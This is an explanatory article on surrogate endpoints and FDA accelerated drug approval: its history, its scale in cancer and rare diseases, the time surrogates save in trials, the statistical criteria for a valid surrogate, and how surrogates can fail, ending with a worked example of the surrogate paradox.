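# Surrogate endpoints and accelerated drug approval: what happens when a cheaper measurement stands in for the outcome

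## What are surrogate endpoints and accelerated approval?

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that researchers use in a clinical trial in place of the outcome patients care about. In a trial of a drug for advanced cancer, for example, tumor shrinkage can serve as a surrogate for survival. Researchers can scan patients every few weeks and, within months, count how many tumors have shrunk. To learn whether the drug lengthens life, they have to follow patients until enough have died to show a difference, which often takes years and a larger trial. A drug that shrinks tumors may well lengthen life, but researchers can't tell from the scans alone whether it does.

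Accelerated approval allows the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a drug for a serious condition based on a surrogate that it judges "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The FDA has used it since 1992, when the AIDS epidemic had made slow trials hard to defend. After approval, the company must run further trials to find out whether the benefit is real. Patients get drugs sooner this way, but some of those drugs turn out not to help.

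### Endpoints and the grades of surrogate

An endpoint is what a trial measures to judge a treatment. FDA's *Expedited Program for Serious Conditions* (2024), a draft guidance for drug companies, defines a clinical endpoint as a direct measure of a drug's effect on how a patient feels, functions or survives. Examples include symptom relief, better mobility and longer life.

A biomarker is a measured sign of a healthy or diseased process in the body, or of the body's response to a treatment. Blood pressure, the amount of virus in the blood, and the size of a tumor on a scan are all biomarkers. Researchers use biomarkers to choose patients for a trial and watch for side effects, among other purposes. Only a small share serve as surrogate endpoints. FDA's *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development* explains that surrogate endpoints are expected to predict clinical benefit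 but do not measure it themselves.

Surrogates differ in how much evidence supports them, and the difference has legal consequences. A validated surrogate has a clear biological mechanism and strong clinical data showing that an effect on the surrogate predicts a specific benefit. Blood pressure qualifies because many trials of many kinds of drug have shown that lowering it reduces strokes. The maker of a new blood pressure drug can therefore run a fairly small, quick trial that measures blood pressure rather than waiting for strokes to happen.

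A "reasonably likely" surrogate is supported by a good mechanistic explanation or good population data, but there is too little clinical data to validate it. In pulmonary tuberculosis, the FDA has accepted a change in sputum cultures from positive to negative as reasonably likely to predict that the infection will resolve. In sickle cell disease, it has accepted a rise in hemoglobin of more than 1 gram per deciliter after 24 weeks of treatment as reasonably likely to predict that patients will feel or function better.

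Many other biomarkers are only correlated with the disease, and these cannot support either kind of approval. The FDA's own example is fever. A fever-reducing drug lowers the temperature of a patient with an infection, but this doesn't show whether the drug affects the infection. Correlation among patients is therefore not enough. According to *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026), a surrogate must predict how the clinical measure changes after treatment. HDL cholesterol, known as "good" cholesterol, failed this test. People with more of it have fewer heart attacks, but drugs that raise it did not bring the expected benefit. Statisticians test a surrogate by comparing treatment effects on it with treatment effects on the clinical measure across many trials.

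The FDA also recognizes intermediate clinical endpoints. These measure a real effect on the patient that researchers can observe before the death or irreversible harm the drug is meant to prevent. The agency gave accelerated approval to a treatment for boys with cerebral adrenoleukodystrophy, a rare and destructive brain disease, based on survival without major disability at 24 months. The company then had to show that the effect lasted.

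Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, the FDA must publish the surrogates it has accepted, and it updates the list every six months. FDA's *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval* gives, for each disease and patient group, the surrogate and the type of approval it can support. A few of its entries for adults:

| Disease | Surrogate endpoint | Type of approval |
|---|---|---|
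| High cholesterol | LDL ("bad") cholesterol in the blood | Traditional |
| High blood pressure | Blood pressure | Traditional |
| Type 2 diabetes | Hemoglobin A1C, a marker of average blood sugar | Traditional |
| HIV infection | Undetectable virus in the blood | Traditional |
| Alzheimer's disease | Reduction in amyloid plaques, protein deposits in the brain | Accelerated |
| Duchenne muscular dystrophy | Dystrophin, a muscle protein, in skeletal muscle | Accelerated |
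| Many solid tumors | Durable response rate; progression-free survival | Either, depending on context |

The FDA decides case by case whether to accept a surrogate listed in its table, and one that works for one kind of drug or patient may not work for another. Bone mineral density, for instance, can support approval of an osteoporosis drug for men only after spinal fracture trials have shown that the drug works in postmenopausal women. The agency omits a surrogate that once supported accelerated approval if later trials failed to show the expected benefit. When the table was new, RAPS (2018), a professional society for regulatory specialists, quoted a critic who objected that the table did not name the drugs or give the strength of the correlation between surrogate and outcome. The current version still has no column for either, so readers cannot tell from it how good any surrogate is.

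### How cancer trials measure a drug's effect

The most trustworthy design is the randomized controlled trial, in which researchers randomly assign patients to the new drug or to a comparison, such as a placebo or the standard treatment. Random assignment tends to make the two groups alike in everything else, so if their outcomes differ by more than luck would explain, the drug is probably the reason. In a single-arm trial, every patient receives the new drug and there is no comparison group.

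Cancer researchers rely on three main measures:

- The response rate is the share of patients whose tumors shrink by at least a set amount. A "durable" response is one that lasts.
- Progression-free survival (PFS) is the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies, whichever comes first. It includes deaths, but the FDA lists it as a surrogate, and a tumor can grow on a scan before the patient feels any change.
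- Overall survival (OS) is the time from entering the trial until death from any cause. It is a clinical endpoint, and the hardest of the three to argue with.

A single-arm trial can produce a meaningful response rate because, as Precision Medicine Online notes, tumors typically do not shrink on their own. If tumors shrink in a third of patients, the drug very probably caused it. The same trial is much less informative about survival, because patients fit enough to join a trial might have lived longer than average anyway, and researchers cannot separate that advantage from the drug's effect without a comparison group.

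Randomized trials usually report PFS and OS as a hazard ratio, the rate of an event in the treated group divided by the rate in the control group. A hazard ratio of 0.75 for OS means that, at any given time, treated patients are dying at three quarters the rate of control patients. The ratio alone does not show how much time patients gain. If deaths come at a steady rate in both groups, a ratio of 0.75 corresponds to an increase in median survival from 12 months to 16, or from 4 months to a little over 5.

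### The standard of "substantial evidence"

US law requires "substantial evidence" that a drug works before the FDA may approve it. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), a law firm's advisory, traces the phrase to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which requires "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts. Under FDA regulations, the controls are meant to distinguish a drug's effect from a spontaneous change in the disease, a placebo effect or biased observation.

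For a long time the FDA's default was two such trials. Since 1997 the law has also allowed one trial with "confirmatory evidence" from elsewhere, such as studies of a related drug or data on the biological mechanism. (This evidence is different from the confirmatory trial that follows an accelerated approval.) Prasad and Makary (2026), two senior FDA officials at the time, announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that the single trial would become the norm, though the statute did not change. In June 2026 the agency issued a revised draft guidance built around the one-trial approach. The draft states a preference for clinical endpoints "when feasible" and treats surrogates as an alternative, which Arnold & Porter read as a possible sign of a wider shift on accelerated approval.

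Drugs given accelerated approval must meet the same statutory standards for safety and effectiveness as any other drug, but the company has to prove something different. It must supply substantial evidence that the drug affects the surrogate endpoint, for example by shrinking tumors or clearing amyloid. It needs only enough evidence to show that this effect is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. Most disputes about the pathway concern whether the surrogate predicts that benefit.

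### Accelerated approval step by step

To qualify for accelerated approval, a drug must treat a serious or life-threatening condition and offer a meaningful advantage over existing treatments. The FDA generally interprets the second requirement to mean that the drug must address an unmet medical need. A drug that works about as well as existing treatments can meet this requirement if, for example, it acts by a different mechanism and may help patients who don't respond to those treatments. The law also requires the agency to consider how severe the condition is and how rare or common it is.

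The company then has to show that the drug affects the surrogate and justify the choice of surrogate. The FDA calls the decision a judgment based on biological plausibility and data. Proof that the drug is active in the body is not enough. The strongest support comes from earlier trials of treatments that improved the clinical outcome, if the treatments with larger effects on the surrogate also helped patients more. Such trials often do not exist for rare diseases, so the agency relies instead on animal studies, population data and knowledge of how the disease works. The size of the effect also matters, particularly when the drug carries serious risks.

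Before approving the drug, the FDA sets conditions for the confirmatory trial that the company will run to check the prediction. These can include enrollment targets and a completion date. Under powers that Congress granted in 2022, the agency generally intends to require that the trial be underway before approval. It advises companies not to use the pathway if an adequate confirmatory trial would be infeasible.

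Once the drug is approved, doctors can prescribe it. Its label must describe the uncertainty about its benefit, and the company has to report on the confirmatory trial about every 180 days. FDA's *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025) warns that the smaller or shorter trials behind these approvals may also leave doctors and patients with less information than usual about rare or delayed side effects.

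The confirmatory trial is commonly randomized and generally measures a clinical endpoint in the same kind of patients. Enrolling them can be difficult once the drug is on the market, because patients who can get it from their doctor have little reason to risk assignment to the comparison group. Companies developing cancer drugs often run the trial in patients with an earlier stage of the same disease instead. The FDA sometimes considers a longer evaluation appropriate instead of a clinical endpoint.

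If the trial verifies the benefit, the FDA releases the company from the requirement, which is informally called conversion to traditional approval. If it doesn't, the agency may withdraw the approval. The agency can also withdraw approval if the company doesn't pursue the trial diligently, if other evidence shows the drug is not safe or effective as used, or if the company promotes the drug with false or misleading material.

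A drug's accelerated approval can end with conversion to traditional approval or with the drug leaving the market. FDA's *CDER Drug and Biologic Accelerated Approvals Based on a Surrogate Endpoint* (2025) includes a cancer drug with each outcome. Elahere, for a form of ovarian cancer that resists platinum chemotherapy, received accelerated approval in November 2022 and traditional approval in March 2024. Exkivity, for a genetic subtype of lung cancer, received accelerated approval in September 2021 and left the market in July 2024 without receiving traditional approval.

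### Surrogates in traditional approval

Drugs often receive traditional approval without anyone having measured how patients feel, function or survive. A company can win traditional approval for a cholesterol drug by showing that it lowers LDL cholesterol, without counting heart attacks, because the FDA accepts LDL as a validated surrogate. Between 2010 and 2012, the FDA approved 45 percent of new drugs based on some kind of surrogate.

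*Premarket Pivotal Trial End Points and Postmarketing Requirements for FDA Breakthrough Therapies* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2024) examined 157 approvals from 2013 to 2023 of drugs with "breakthrough" status. The FDA gives this status to treatments that look substantially better than existing ones. Of the 105 traditional approvals, 61 (58 percent) relied on pivotal trials whose main endpoints were all surrogates. The FDA required a further study to confirm efficacy for 4 of those 61, but for all 52 accelerated approvals in the sample.

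That gap is reasonable where the surrogate is as well tested as blood pressure. But for 10 of the 61, Mooghali and colleagues could not find the surrogate in the FDA's public table. A surrogate missing from the table may still be good, but outsiders have no public listing to check. With an accelerated approval, the FDA at least says openly that the benefit is unproven, and the company has a duty to test it.

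### The scale of the pathway

The FDA granted 278 accelerated approvals between 1992 and 2021, according to Kaltenboeck and colleagues, who say about 200 drugs are now on the market under the pathway. The agency's more recent lists total 369 approvals. Its drug center counted 333 as of June 30, 2025, up from 253 at the end of 2020, and FDA's *CBER Drug and Biologic Accelerated Approvals Based on a Surrogate Endpoint* (2025) lists another 36 from the center that handles vaccines and gene therapies.

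One medicine can appear several times in these counts, once for each disease or even each formulation. Ojemda, for a childhood brain tumor, has one entry as a tablet and another as a liquid. *Trends and Postmarketing Outcomes of Accelerated Approvals*, an analysis of FDA data by the consultancy Precision AQ, reports that 160 of the 1,208 original applications the drug center approved from 1992 to 2025 (13 percent) went through the accelerated pathway.

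Cancer accounts for 70 percent of the 291 accelerated approvals whose outcomes Precision AQ tracked, a count that includes new uses of existing drugs. Infectious diseases account for 13 percent, and the rest cover a wide range of conditions. In February 2026, the FDA gave accelerated approval to navepegritide for children with achondroplasia, the most common form of dwarfism, using their growth rate as the surrogate (HCPLive, 2026).

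## What pushed the FDA toward surrogates?

The FDA wrote the accelerated approval rule with AIDS in mind, when the disease killed nearly everyone who developed it. The agency now uses the same rule for a growth disorder in children. An earlier law had made drug approval slower, and AIDS patients, a deregulating White House, Congress and the drug industry later pushed the FDA toward wider use of surrogates, each for different reasons.

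### The 1962 effectiveness requirement

Until 1962, a company that wanted to sell a new drug in the United States had to show the FDA only that it was safe. Congress changed this after thalidomide, a sedative sold mainly outside the country, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. The Kefauver-Harris Amendments required companies to provide "substantial evidence" that their drugs worked. Companies now had to run controlled trials, which took years. By the late 1980s, a drug took an average of eight years to go from its first human test to approval, according to FDA's *Investigational New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biological Drug Product Regulations* (1988).

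The law left open which outcomes those trials had to measure, so the FDA could approve blood pressure drugs because they lowered blood pressure and cholesterol drugs because they lowered cholesterol. The FDA's *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biological Drug Product Regulations; Accelerated Approval* (1992), the text of the accelerated approval rule, cites both as precedents. Clinical trials supported using blood pressure as a surrogate, but the case for cholesterol rested on population and animal studies, and the agency conceded that there was still considerable debate about who would benefit from lowering it. The FDA was accepting surrogates well before the AIDS epidemic, but it generally wanted strong evidence for them first.

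### AIDS and the demand for speed

People with AIDS could not wait eight years. Patients and advocacy groups demanded that the FDA rethink how it approved drugs for fatal diseases with no cure, according to the biotechnology industry's trade association (BIO, 2022). On October 11, 1988, the activist group ACT UP brought more than a thousand demonstrators to the agency's headquarters in Maryland. Ten days later, the FDA published new procedures for life-threatening and severely debilitating illnesses.

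The protest cannot have been the only cause, because the FDA was already working on the procedures. Vice President George H. W. Bush, who chaired a White House task force on cutting regulation, had asked the agency for them on August 3. The FDA also met with AIDS groups while drafting them.

The FDA modeled its 1988 procedures on the approval of zidovudine (AZT), the first drug it approved against HIV, which went from first human test to approval in two years. Companies usually test a drug in three phases, starting with 10 to 50 patients and ending with several hundred or more. With AZT, a well-designed second-phase trial found such a large improvement in survival that the FDA did not wait for a third phase. The 1988 procedures let other companies try the same approach by agreeing early with the agency on the design of a second-phase trial that could support approval. They also directed reviewers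 to consider how severe the disease was and whether other treatments existed, since very sick patients are generally willing to accept more risk.

AZT's approval was based on survival, however, and the 1988 procedures were still designed for trials that measured death or major disability. Companies developing the next HIV drugs had to test them against AZT or in patients who had already taken it, so they could not count on showing as large a survival difference as quickly. For didanosine (ddI) in 1991, and for zalcitabine (ddC) combined with AZT in 1992, the FDA accepted a rise in CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys, as evidence. "We took a risk when we approved ddI," FDA Commissioner David Kessler said, according to BioWorld, a trade news service. He thought later data had, on balance, proved the agency right, and he called the ddI decision a model for accelerated approval.

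### The 1992 rule

The FDA proposed the accelerated approval rule in April 1992 and issued it that December. Most of the 54 comments it received supported faster approval, but some raised a legal objection. One commenter argued that a surrogate is only "a hypothetical construct" without compelling evidence that it predicts clinical outcomes, and that the rule would let belief replace evidence. Paul Leber, who directed the FDA division that reviewed drugs for the brain and nervous system, agreed. He wrote that the rule relied on "the speculations of experts" about unvalidated surrogates, according to Pink Sheet's *FDA Accelerated Approval Reg Is Inconsistent With FD&C Act*.

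The agency replied that the legal standard had not changed, because companies would still need well-controlled trials to prove the effect on the surrogate. It admitted that its judgment of what that effect meant for patients could be wrong. A surrogate might have no causal connection to the outcome, or a drug might have less benefit and more side effects than a small, short trial would show. As an example, the agency cited a trial in which drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats increased deaths.

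Other commenters saw no need for a rule, since the FDA had just approved two HIV drugs on CD4 counts without one. The agency answered that those approvals had been unusually safe because government-run trials measuring clinical outcomes were nearly complete, and both companies had agreed in advance to withdraw the drugs quickly if they failed. The agency could not rely on such protection every time. The 1992 rule therefore required companies to verify the benefit of drugs approved on weaker surrogates.

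One commenter suggested asking Congress to change the law instead of issuing a regulation. The FDA decided it already had the authority, so the pathway began as a regulation, and Congress added it to the statute only later.

### User fees and later laws

Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act in the same year. Drug companies began paying the FDA fees, and in return the agency committed to deadlines for reviewing their applications. The fees rose from nearly $30 million in 1993 to $908 million in 2018, according to Advisory Board (2020), a health care research firm. By then they covered 80 percent of drug reviewers' salaries. Darrow, Avorn and Kesselheim (2017), in *Speed, Safety, and Industry Funding*, credit the fees with faster approvals at an agency that lacked adequate public funding.

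The link between user fees and surrogates is indirect. The fee program's deadlines limit how long the FDA takes to review an application, whether the trial measured survival or tumor size. But the program expires every five years, and Congress has to renew it because the agency depends on the money. Legislators have used the renewal bills to make other changes, and those passed in 1997 and 2012 wrote parts of accelerated approval into statute.

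The 2012 law required the FDA to weigh how rare and how severe a condition is, which helped companies working on rare diseases. It also created the "breakthrough" status. RAPS's *Do FDA's Reforms Need Reforming* reports that the share of new drugs using at least one of the FDA's programs for speeding up drugs rose from 48 percent in 1986–1996 to 64 percent in 2008–2018. According to Advisory Board, Jonathan Darrow, lead author on the study behind those figures, told reporters that it implied "a gradual erosion of the evidence that's required for FDA approval."

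Besides the public list of accepted surrogates, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 set up a formal process through which the FDA can qualify a biomarker for any company to use. To qualify a surrogate, the agency requires evidence from many randomized trials. Institute for Progress' *Proxy Praxis* (2025) describes how slow the process has been. Osteoporosis trials had recorded bone mineral density for decades when researchers began work on qualifying it in 2013, but the FDA did not qualify it until December 2025. Only four other surrogates were then in the queue. Meanwhile, the agency continued to accept surrogates case by case.

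Companies have also submitted fewer studies per drug since the 2016 Act. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that from 2017 new drugs most often had only one supporting study. The 1997 law had already made that possible, so the timing alone does not show that the 2016 Act was responsible. Congress did not tighten the rules for accelerated approval until 2022.

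### How much time a surrogate saves

When researchers compare survival or progression between two groups, the precision of the result depends on the number of events (deaths or progressions) more than on the number of patients. With equal groups, the standard error of the logarithm of the hazard ratio is about 2/√d, where d is the number of events. For a result to be significant at the usual two-sided 5 percent level, the estimate has to lie at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have an 80 percent chance of getting such a result, researchers need the true effect to be a further 0.84 standard errors away. Solving for d gives the number of events they need:

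d = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln HR)²

For a drug with a hazard ratio of 0.70, this comes to about 247 events.

Suppose a company enrolls 400 patients on the same day, half in each group, and that events occur at a steady rate. If median PFS in the control group is 6 months, researchers will have their 247 events after about 10 months. If they measure OS instead, and the control group's median is 24 months, they will wait about 40 months.

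This comparison understates the difficulty of using survival as an endpoint, because it assumes the drug has the same hazard ratio for survival as for PFS. A ratio of 0.70 would raise median PFS from 6 months to 8.6 and median survival from 24 months to 34. But a drug that holds a tumor back for less than three months will probably not add ten months of life, and patients in the control group may receive other effective drugs once their cancer grows, which narrows the difference in survival further. If the hazard ratio for survival is 0.85, researchers need about 1,190 deaths, which a trial of 400 patients can't supply. The company would have to enroll around 1,800 people to observe that many deaths in 40 months.

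In practice, surrogates have saved less time than the example suggests. Chen, Joshi and colleagues (2019), in *Estimation of Study Time Reduction Using Surrogate End Points*, studied the trials behind 188 cancer approvals from 2006 to 2017. For advanced cancers, the median time from the first patient's enrollment to the analysis the FDA relied on was 25 months for trials that used response rate, 31 for progression-free survival and 33 for overall survival. The overall survival group included a few trials of patient-reported outcomes.

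In those raw figures, PFS saved almost no time. But survival trials typically enrolled patients much faster than response-rate trials did. After adjusting for enrollment speed and the number of earlier treatments patients had received, Chen and colleagues estimated that PFS saved an average of 11 months and response rate saved 19, relative to a typical survival trial lasting about 46 months. They calculated that waiting for survival data would lengthen a drug's total development time by about 12 percent.

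The saving is smaller partly because real trials take months or years to enroll patients, whatever they measure, and partly because the FDA often wants to see that tumor responses last. The estimate may also be too low, because companies presumably choose OS more often when patients are likely to die soon. Some of the PFS trials could therefore have taken much longer if they had measured OS instead.

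The time saving was least apparent in patients who had already had two or more treatments. Response-rate trials in this group took a median of 26 months, compared with 23 for survival trials, although there were only three survival trials. Yet the FDA relied on response rate most in this group, for 19 of 24 approvals. Speed alone does not explain that choice, but response-rate trials also need fewer patients and often no control group, which makes them cheaper and easier to run.

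For some drugs the gain was much larger. Merck estimates that accelerated approval brought its cancer drug Keytruda to patients about three years sooner, according to Kaltenboeck and colleagues. That estimate is for one very successful drug, and it measures how much earlier the drug was approved, not how much shorter a trial was.

### From HIV to cancer to rare disease

The FDA first used accelerated approval mainly for HIV and other infections, but cancer soon overtook them. Chen, Haslam and Prasad (2020), in *FDA Acceptance of Surrogate End Points for Cancer Drug Approval*, counted 194 cancer approvals that rested on response rate or PFS between 1992 and mid-2019:

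| Period | Accelerated approvals | Traditional approvals |
|---|---|---|
| 1992–1995 | 0 | 2 |
| 1996–1999 | 6 | 6 |
| 2000–2003 | 9 | 7 |
| 2004–2007 | 9 | 18 |
| 2008–2011 | 8 | 11 |
| 2012–2015 | 23 | 25 |
| 2016–2019 | 34 | 36 |

More than a third of the total came in the last four years. The two columns rise together, so the growth extended beyond the pathway that Congress and the FDA built for unproven surrogates.

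Other diseases followed slowly. Sasinowski and Varond (2016), in *FDA's Flexibility in Subpart H Approvals*, found only 19 accelerated approvals outside AIDS and cancer in the program's first 24 years. But AJMC's *Concerns Persist Over Reliance on Surrogate Endpoints in FDA Accelerated Approvals* reports that products for conditions other than cancer made up 24.3 percent of accelerated approvals from 2013 to 2024. Many of these conditions are rare, and the event formula shows why drug developers want surrogates for them. If a disease affects a few hundred people and worsens over decades, no company can collect 247 events in a reasonable time.

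### Surrogates without the duty to confirm

In a study published in JAMA on July 30, 2026, Brian Shkabari and colleagues examined 385 approvals of drugs for adult cancers, excluding blood cancers, from 2006 to 2025. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*, reports that most of the approvals relied on surrogates, 60 percent were for new uses of existing drugs, and most were traditional, with a little over a quarter accelerated.

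The evidence behind the approvals also changed over the two decades:

| Share of approvals | 2006–2010 | 2021–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main endpoint: overall survival | 40% | 18.7% |
| Main endpoint: progression-free survival | 36.7% | 32.9% |
| Main endpoint: response rate | 10% | 42.6% |
| Single-arm trial | 12.9% | 37.2% |

*An empirical analysis of overall survival in drug approvals* similarly found that 22 percent of 392 cancer approvals from 2006 to 2023 were based on overall survival.

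Shkabari and colleagues argue that the FDA uses accelerated approval too little. They warn that without the pathway's requirement for confirmatory studies, nobody may check whether a drug helps patients. They are especially concerned about response rate, which correlates with overall survival more weakly than progression-free survival does.

The FDA's practice is partly defensible because companies usually seek a drug's first approval on thin evidence and test later uses more rigorously. According to the limbic, a medical news site, 45 percent of cancer drugs' first uses went through the accelerated pathway, compared with 22 percent of second uses, and the later uses more often had support from large randomized trials against an active treatment.

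That defense does not apply to traditional approvals based on single-arm trials. In *Feasibility of Randomized Controlled Trials for Cancer Drugs*, Rittberg, Czaykowski and Niraula (2021) identified 31 approvals for solid tumors between 2010 and 2019 that were based on single-arm trials. Seven were traditional approvals, with no further trial required.

### Why the use of surrogates kept growing

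Patient demand explains the FDA's early use of surrogates better than its later use. In 1988 people with AIDS had one approved drug against the virus and organized to get more. Cancer patients and families of children with rare diseases still press for early access, but many recent approvals are for diseases that already have several drugs. Rittberg and colleagues found that 28 of the 31 single-arm approvals they studied had an existing treatment that could have served as a comparison.

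Companies often point to the small number of patients available. Genetic testing has divided common cancers into many smaller diseases, and a drug may work in only one of them. Of the 16 new cancer drugs the FDA approved in 2025, four were for different molecular subsets of the most common type of lung cancer, according to *FDA 2025 Cancer Drug Approvals*.

Rittberg and colleagues tested this explanation by designing a hypothetical randomized trial for each single-arm approval where the data allowed, using the same 80 percent power and 5 percent significance level as the example above. They assumed that yearly enrollment would equal 5 percent of annual US deaths from the cancer in question. In 22 of 26 cases, companies could have enrolled enough patients within two years to compare response rates in a randomized trial. Of 17 randomized trials measuring PFS, 16 would have taken no longer than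 the corresponding single-arm trial. Even the rarest of the three lung cancer subtypes they examined causes more than a thousand US deaths a year.

The exercise is limited because only five approvals had enough data to design a survival trial, and real patients may refuse to join one that could assign them to an older treatment. The researchers called the results "thought provoking rather than definitive." Still, the results suggest that a scarcity of patients explains the use of surrogates for the rarest cancers but for few of the others.

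Advances in biology are a better reason for the growing use of response rate. In the JAMA study, chemotherapy fell from 40 percent of approvals in 2006–2010 to 3.9 percent in 2021–2025, as drugs aimed at specific mutations or at the immune system replaced it. Some of these drugs shrink tumors in more than half of patients, a result that is unlikely to be chance even without a control group. But the FDA has also accepted much weaker results. It approved the immunotherapy avelumab for bladder and related cancers after tumors shrank in 13 percent of patients, and four of the 31 single-arm approvals went to drugs with a lower response rate than the existing treatment.

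Better drugs do not make a surrogate better tested. In 64 of the 194 approvals that Chen, Haslam and Prasad counted, the FDA accepted the surrogate for the first time in that type of cancer. For 39 of those 64, they found no documented correlation between the surrogate and survival.

Commercial pressure applies to both common and rare diseases. Companies usually file patents long before approval, so each year of testing leaves one less year of protected sales. According to the Institute for Progress, companies routinely pay more than $100 million for vouchers that entitle them to an FDA review four to six months shorter. Small biotechnology firms may also need the revenue from an early approval to keep operating.

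There is some evidence that this affects which drugs companies develop. Institute for Progress cites a 2015 study in which economists compared blood cancers, where 92 percent of approvals relied on surrogates, with solid tumors, where 53 percent did. Blood cancers attracted 112 percent more private research money. The economists estimated that bringing a drug to market one year sooner raises investment by 7 to 23 percent, and PFS saves almost that much time, 11 months. Blood cancers may also have attracted money because their biology was easier to work with, so the comparison doesn't precisely measure the effect of surrogates. But commercial incentives, unlike scarcity and urgency, do explain why companies ran single-arm trials more often in lung cancer, the deadliest cancer in the country, than in any other cancer.

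## When does a surrogate predict the outcome?

For many of the cancer surrogates that the FDA accepted, Chen, Haslam and Prasad found no documented correlation with survival. Even a correlation would not have been enough to show that treatments that improve the surrogate also improve survival. For example, doctors often give breast cancer patients drugs before surgery. A patient has a pathological complete response (pCR) if pathologists then find no cancer left in the tissue that the surgeon removes. In a pooled analysis of 12 randomized trials with 11,955 patients, those who had a pCR did far better than those who did not, with a hazard ratio of 0.44 for event-free survival (roughly the time until the cancer progresses or returns or the patient dies). Yet treatments that produced more complete responses did not reliably lengthen event-free survival, as Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022) explain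 in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*.

The two findings are compatible because some patients have less dangerous cancers than others. A less dangerous tumor is more likely to disappear before surgery and less likely to come back afterward, whichever drug the patient takes. So pCR and survival are correlated among patients even if a drug's effect on one is unrelated to its effect on the other. Researchers can adjust only for the risk factors they know about, such as tumor stage.

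### Prentice's criteria

The biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed the first formal standard for surrogates in 1989. Under his standard, a trial using the surrogate should be able to detect an effect if the treatment affects the outcome, and should find no effect if it doesn't.

Statisticians write Z for the treatment a patient receives, S for the surrogate and T for the true outcome. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* gives Prentice's criteria as four conditions:

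- The treatment affects the outcome T.
- The treatment affects the surrogate S.
- The outcome depends on the surrogate.
- Among patients with the same surrogate value, the outcome does not depend on the treatment.

The last condition is the central one. In symbols:

f(T | S, Z) = f(T | S)

Here f(T | S) is the distribution of outcomes among patients with a given surrogate value. If blood pressure met the condition as a surrogate for stroke, two groups of patients with the same blood pressure would have the same risk of stroke, even if only one group had used a drug to reach it.

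To see why this matters, break the outcome in each arm of a trial down by surrogate value:

f(T | Z) = Σ f(T | S = s, Z) × P(S = s | Z)

The sum runs over all possible values s of the surrogate. Under Prentice's condition, Z drops out of the first term. The treatment can then change outcomes only by changing how many patients have each surrogate value.

Drug approval requires the opposite inference, from an effect on the surrogate to an effect on the outcome. Weir and Taylor (2022) note in *Informed decision-making* that, for this inference, Prentice also required the change in the surrogate to alter the average risk. Otherwise, a drug could change a surrogate that takes many values but leave the average risk the same, because it helps some patients and harms others by equal amounts.

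### Why the central condition is hard to establish

Researchers test the condition by fitting a statistical model that predicts the outcome from both the treatment and the surrogate. If the surrogate captures the treatment's whole effect on the outcome, including the treatment should not improve the prediction. But a small trial can miss even a large effect that the surrogate does not capture, so a poor surrogate can pass the test.

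The test also needs a trial in which the treatment changed the outcome, since otherwise there is no effect for the surrogate to explain. So someone must already have run the long trial that the surrogate was supposed to replace.

Some statisticians have taken a less strict approach, estimating the proportion of the treatment effect that the surrogate explains. If a drug lowers the logarithm of the hazard by 0.30, but by only 0.12 after adjustment for the surrogate, the surrogate explains 60 percent of the effect. The estimate is very imprecise when the drug's overall effect is small or uncertain. Buyse and colleagues also point out that interpreting the proportion causally requires untestable assumptions.

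A trial randomizes the drug, not the surrogate, so patients with the same surrogate value may differ in other ways. Control patients who reach a good value without the drug may be healthier than treated patients who needed it to get there. *Bayesian meta-analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process*, a paper on combining evidence from several surrogates, stresses that adjusting for a surrogate in a model is not equivalent to controlling it in an experiment.

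*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls Prentice's requirement "a very high, and probably unrealistic standard". *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* likewise describes the criteria as conceptually important but of limited practical use. The criteria still help identify where a surrogate falls short, because a surrogate fails them when a treatment affects patients in some way the surrogate does not capture.

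### How surrogates fail

Fleming and DeMets (1996), in *Surrogate end points in clinical trials*, described several ways this can happen:

- **The surrogate is off the causal path.** The disease changes the marker, but the marker does not contribute to the outcome. A drug can then correct the marker while the disease continues, as in the FDA's example of fever.
- **The disease has other paths to the outcome.** The drug blocks the path that runs through the surrogate and leaves the others open. A treatment given before breast surgery might clear the tumor in the breast, for example, but not cancer cells that have already spread. Buyse and colleagues consider such explanations plausible but say the trial data cannot prove them.
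- **The treatment acts outside the surrogate.** The drug has effects on the patient that do not pass through the marker, such as damage to another organ. The drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats but increased deaths are the best-known example.

A drug can also help patients through a mechanism that leaves the surrogate unchanged, and researchers relying on the surrogate would then abandon a drug that works. This error gets less attention because drugs abandoned early rarely go through the long trials that would reveal it.

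A surrogate can still predict survival when drugs have serious side effects. If every drug of a certain type carries about the same risk of fatal toxicity, those with larger effects on the surrogate will still tend to be better for survival. But if toxicity increases with the effect on the surrogate, as it might at higher doses, a larger effect may not improve survival.

Buyse and colleagues add that even a surrogate on the only causal path can fail to predict the outcome, because doctors see the surrogate and act on it. A breast cancer patient who does not have a pCR may receive more aggressive treatment after surgery. If that treatment works, patients on a drug that produces fewer complete responses may survive as long as those on a drug that produces more, because more of them got the extra treatment.

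### The surrogate paradox

In the worst case, a treatment improves the surrogate, patients with better surrogate values live longer, and yet the treatment increases deaths. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. It requires no unusual arithmetic, as a made-up trial shows:

| | Control arm | Treated arm |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the good surrogate value | 30% | 80% |
| Mortality among those patients | 4% | 8% |
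| Mortality among the rest | 8% | 16% |
| Overall mortality | 6.8% | 9.6% |

Overall mortality is the average of the two groups' mortality rates, weighted by group size. In the control arm it is 0.30 × 4% + 0.70 × 8% = 6.8%, and in the treated arm it is 0.80 × 8% + 0.20 × 16% = 9.6%.

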